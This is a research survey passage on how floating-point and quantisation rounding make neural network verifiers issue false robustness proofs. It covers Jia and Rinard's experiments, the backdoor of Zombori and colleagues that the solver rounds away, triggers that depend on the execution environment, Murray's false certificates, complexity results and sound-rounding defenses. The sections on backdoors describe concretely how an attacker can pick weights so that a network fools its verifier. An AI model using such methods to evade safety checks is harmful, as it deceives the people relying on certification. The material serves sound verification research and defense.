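Jia and Rinard started from an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. At that point, some permitted change to the image brings the classifier very close to a different answer. They used MIPVerify to find this change, then added random noise of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors made the classifier change its answer.

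They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, with five ways of computing a network's convolutional layers in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. The Winograd method, which is fast but rounds more, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The main fault here is that the verifier modeled the network with exact real numbers, while the network that ran rounded its results. Gurobi also rounds, so some of the proofs may have been wrong even about the real-valued network, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. The experiment also relied on images chosen to leave almost no margin. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds could not settle such close cases.

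### A backdoor that the solver rounds away

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that made the solver itself go wrong. Its central neuron computes

ReLU(ω·b − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight and b equals 1 on half of the input range. On that half, the correct output is 1. If a program adds the 1 before the two huge numbers cancel, the 1 disappears and the output becomes 0.

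Zombori and colleagues assumed that the deployed network adds the 1 last and so computes the correct value. Solvers reorder sums for efficiency, and in this case the reordering caused the 1 to be lost to rounding. The researchers tested 8,500 combinations of weights, with ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer on all of them, with each of three underlying solvers.

They then used this neuron as a switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so it classifies a 3 as a 4. The requirement allowed every pixel to change by 0.1, which is enough to trigger the switch in any image. Every test image therefore had a counterexample, but MIPVerify reported counterexamples for 4.38% of them, the same share as for the classifier without the switch.

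A weight of 10¹⁷ looks suspicious, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. With 20 layers, weights of about 6.5 multiply to 2⁵⁴.

Zombori and colleagues also found a defense against the backdoor: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The huge weights then no longer cancel exactly, which disables the backdoor in about half of the cases. In a case where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy did not change. However, the researchers expect other numerical attacks would get past this defense.

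### When the computer is the trigger

In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity planted backdoors that react to the computer instead of the input. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes their triggers as features of the execution environment, such as the order of addition or the precision. For example, a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right outputs 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The rest of the network can use this value to turn the backdoor on or off.

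The error again arises because the verifier analyses one way of running the network and the user runs another. Slides on the research by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) show that this can happen even when the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For (2⁵³ + 1) + 1, this rounding gives a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which contains the result of adding the numbers in either order. For (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, no step needs rounding, so both bounds are exactly 2⁵³ + 2. If the verifier uses the second order and the network the first, the network outputs 2⁵³, which is outside the proven range.

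### False certificates from an exact program

Murray's own experiments rule out the solver as the cause. They test a program by Tobler and colleagues that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The program bounds how fast the gap between a classifier's two highest scores can shrink as the input changes. If this bound times the permitted change is less than the current gap, the program certifies the image as robust. The method is incomplete and overestimates how much the gap can shrink, so one might expect it to leave enough room for rounding errors.

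A proof over the real numbers does not always hold for the network that runs. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary 32-bit classifiers, but only for permitted changes of about 0.000002 or less. At the sizes of change people normally test, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates.

The outcome was different when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the output layer makes large rounding errors, which remain after the million cancels. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these certificates were false, because the program's mathematics, though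 correct, described the network over the real numbers and not the 32-bit network that ran. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

### Networks with finitely many inputs

Quantisation makes a network faster and smaller by replacing its weights and intermediate values with numbers of a few bits, typically whole numbers with a fixed scale. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) mention that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks.

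Rounding in a quantised network is too coarse to ignore. Consider

M(x) = 4·ReLU(x/4), for x in [0, 1].

Over the real numbers, M(x) = x, so the command always stays within 0.1 of the reading. Suppose the computer stores only multiples of 1/8 and rounds down. The division turns a reading of 0.375 into 0.09375, which rounds to 0, so the command is 0 and the requirement fails. Rounding can also make a false requirement true. "The command is never strictly between 0 and 0.5" is false over the real numbers but true of the quantised network, which outputs only 0, 0.5 and 1.

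Nine runs are enough to establish all this, one for each multiple of 1/8 between 0 and 1. Every network on a digital computer has finitely many possible inputs, so a program that tries them all always terminates. This includes networks with smooth activation functions, because each run produces a definite number and exact ties need no special treatment. It even includes controllers that act forever, if the model of the plant also uses numbers of limited precision. The closed loop then has finitely many states, and the program can follow each run until a state repeats. (A physical plant has no such limit.)

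Trying every input is practical only for very small problems. A single 32-bit input can take about 4.3 billion values, and Manino and colleagues used brute force to determine the correct answers for single activation functions. Five such inputs, as in the aircraft networks, have about 10⁴⁸ combinations. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images with 784 pixels of 8 bits each.

### Are quantised networks harder to verify?

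Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if specifications can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the set of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and most experts believe it is larger than NP. The result therefore suggested that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, for which the problem is NP-complete.

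The proof translates true-or-false formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as

∀p ∃q (p ≠ q),

into queries about networks. There are two cases, p = 0 and p = 1, which the string 01 lists side by side. The value of q in each case is another two-digit string, which the solver has to choose as an input. The specification compares the strings digit by digit and requires p ≠ q in both positions. The input 10 satisfies it. This string is a Skolem function for q, written out as a table.

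With k universal variables, there are 2ᵏ cases, so the strings have 2ᵏ digits. The query stays short because it only specifies the length of the strings, and 2ᵏ takes k + 1 binary digits to write. The network produces the long patterns that list the cases. But a solution can be exponentially longer than the query, so it is no longer a short certificate.

Real hardware does not have numbers with 2ᵏ digits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separated the conditions behind the result:

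| Network | Linear specifications | Specifications about bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not studied |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Quantised to a fixed-point format whose width is part of the query | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Quantised to a floating-point format whose width is part of the query | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE-hardness thus requires both specifications about bits and a query that gives the bit width in binary. If the network already has fixed-width weights, for example 8-bit ones, an input is roughly no longer than the network's description and can be checked quickly by running the network. The problem is then NP-complete, as it is over the real numbers.

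Alsmann and colleagues show that the fixed-point case is in PSPACE by using automata that read numbers digit by digit. Their construction builds on Pierre Wolper and Bernard Boigelot's automata for linear arithmetic. The automaton guesses which ReLUs are active and stores the carries. It has too many states to list, but a program can generate them one at a time with little memory. In floating-point arithmetic, the automaton must also shift numbers to align their digits before adding them, which may require storing a very long string. If the format's exponent has a fixed number of bits, the shifts stay short and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

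Existing solvers may not work equally well on two problems in the same complexity class. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase with many flat steps, which linear programming handles badly. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated the network into a formula about bits. Their test network used 6-bit numbers and had about 52,650 parameters. When each pixel in an image of a digit could change by one step, their solver settled all 99 queries. With four steps, it settled 56%, while the best earlier method settled 1%.

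More recent work also covers attacks that flip stored bits (*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, 2025) and the error that quantisation introduces (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026).

### Exact checking and careful rounding

Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic protects against rounding in the solver. It would have exposed the false proofs that Zombori and colleagues obtained from MIPVerify, because exact arithmetic does not round away the 1. It would not help with false certificates like those in Murray's experiments, which came from a program that already used exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard note that an exact proof applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that supports this.

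Another fix is to round all bounds outward. According to Murray, PyRAT does this for its own calculations, while α-β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume that both the network and their own calculations use real arithmetic. Most proofs in the yearly competition are therefore about idealised networks that compute with real numbers.

To cover the deployed network as well, bounds must include its rounding errors for whatever order it adds numbers in. For a single sum of n numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, a classical estimate limits the error in any order to about (n − 1)·2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For 2⁵³, 1 and 1, this limit is about 2, and the two results above differ by exactly 2. Continental announces two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that take the order of addition into account.

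### How large a margin is enough?

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a requirement with a margin guarantees nothing by itself, because the rounding error may be larger than the margin. An example of such a margin is proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999. In Murray's altered classifiers, the rounding error was about a million times larger than in the originals.

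A margin does work if someone proves that it exceeds the rounding error. Murray calculates how much the 32-bit outputs can differ from the exact ones for every permitted input, and requires the gap between the scores to cover this error too. The resulting program rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. The table shows the percentage of test images that each tool both classified correctly and certified. ERAN is an older verifier that also accounts for rounding.

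| Images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
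| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

"With measurements" means that the program also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to estimate the error more tightly. ERAN's figures are for a smaller set of permitted changes. Its 32-bit figures come from a setting that accounts for only part of the rounding, so a fully sound version would do no better.

For most of these networks, Murray's method loses few certificates when it accounts for rounding, but the loss depends on precision. Neither tool lost any certificates with 64-bit numbers, and neither could certify any images with 16-bit numbers. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but these figures come from separate Python code without such a proof.

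### Verifying the code that runs

A verifier can also analyse the program that computes the network, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per task, the tools gave a correct answer on 11% of tasks on average and a wrong one on 3%. CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but also gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong answers.

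Code also doesn't fully describe what a computer does. Graphics cards split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which the partial sums are added can change between runs. According to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural network computations, some systems force such computations to be repeatable, but this makes them slower and takes engineering work. A proof for one order does not necessarily hold for the others, so a verifier has to cover every order that can occur.

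Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network so that the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Suppose all weights and all values passed between layers are multiples of 1/16. Every exact product, and hence every exact sum, is then a multiple of 1/256. If the rounding error in a sum is always below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value on any computer. The solver and the deployed network then compute the same function, so a complete and correctly implemented solver gives an answer that holds for both. The engineer has to train a network that works well with such coarse numbers, and the solver has to handle the step functions they create.
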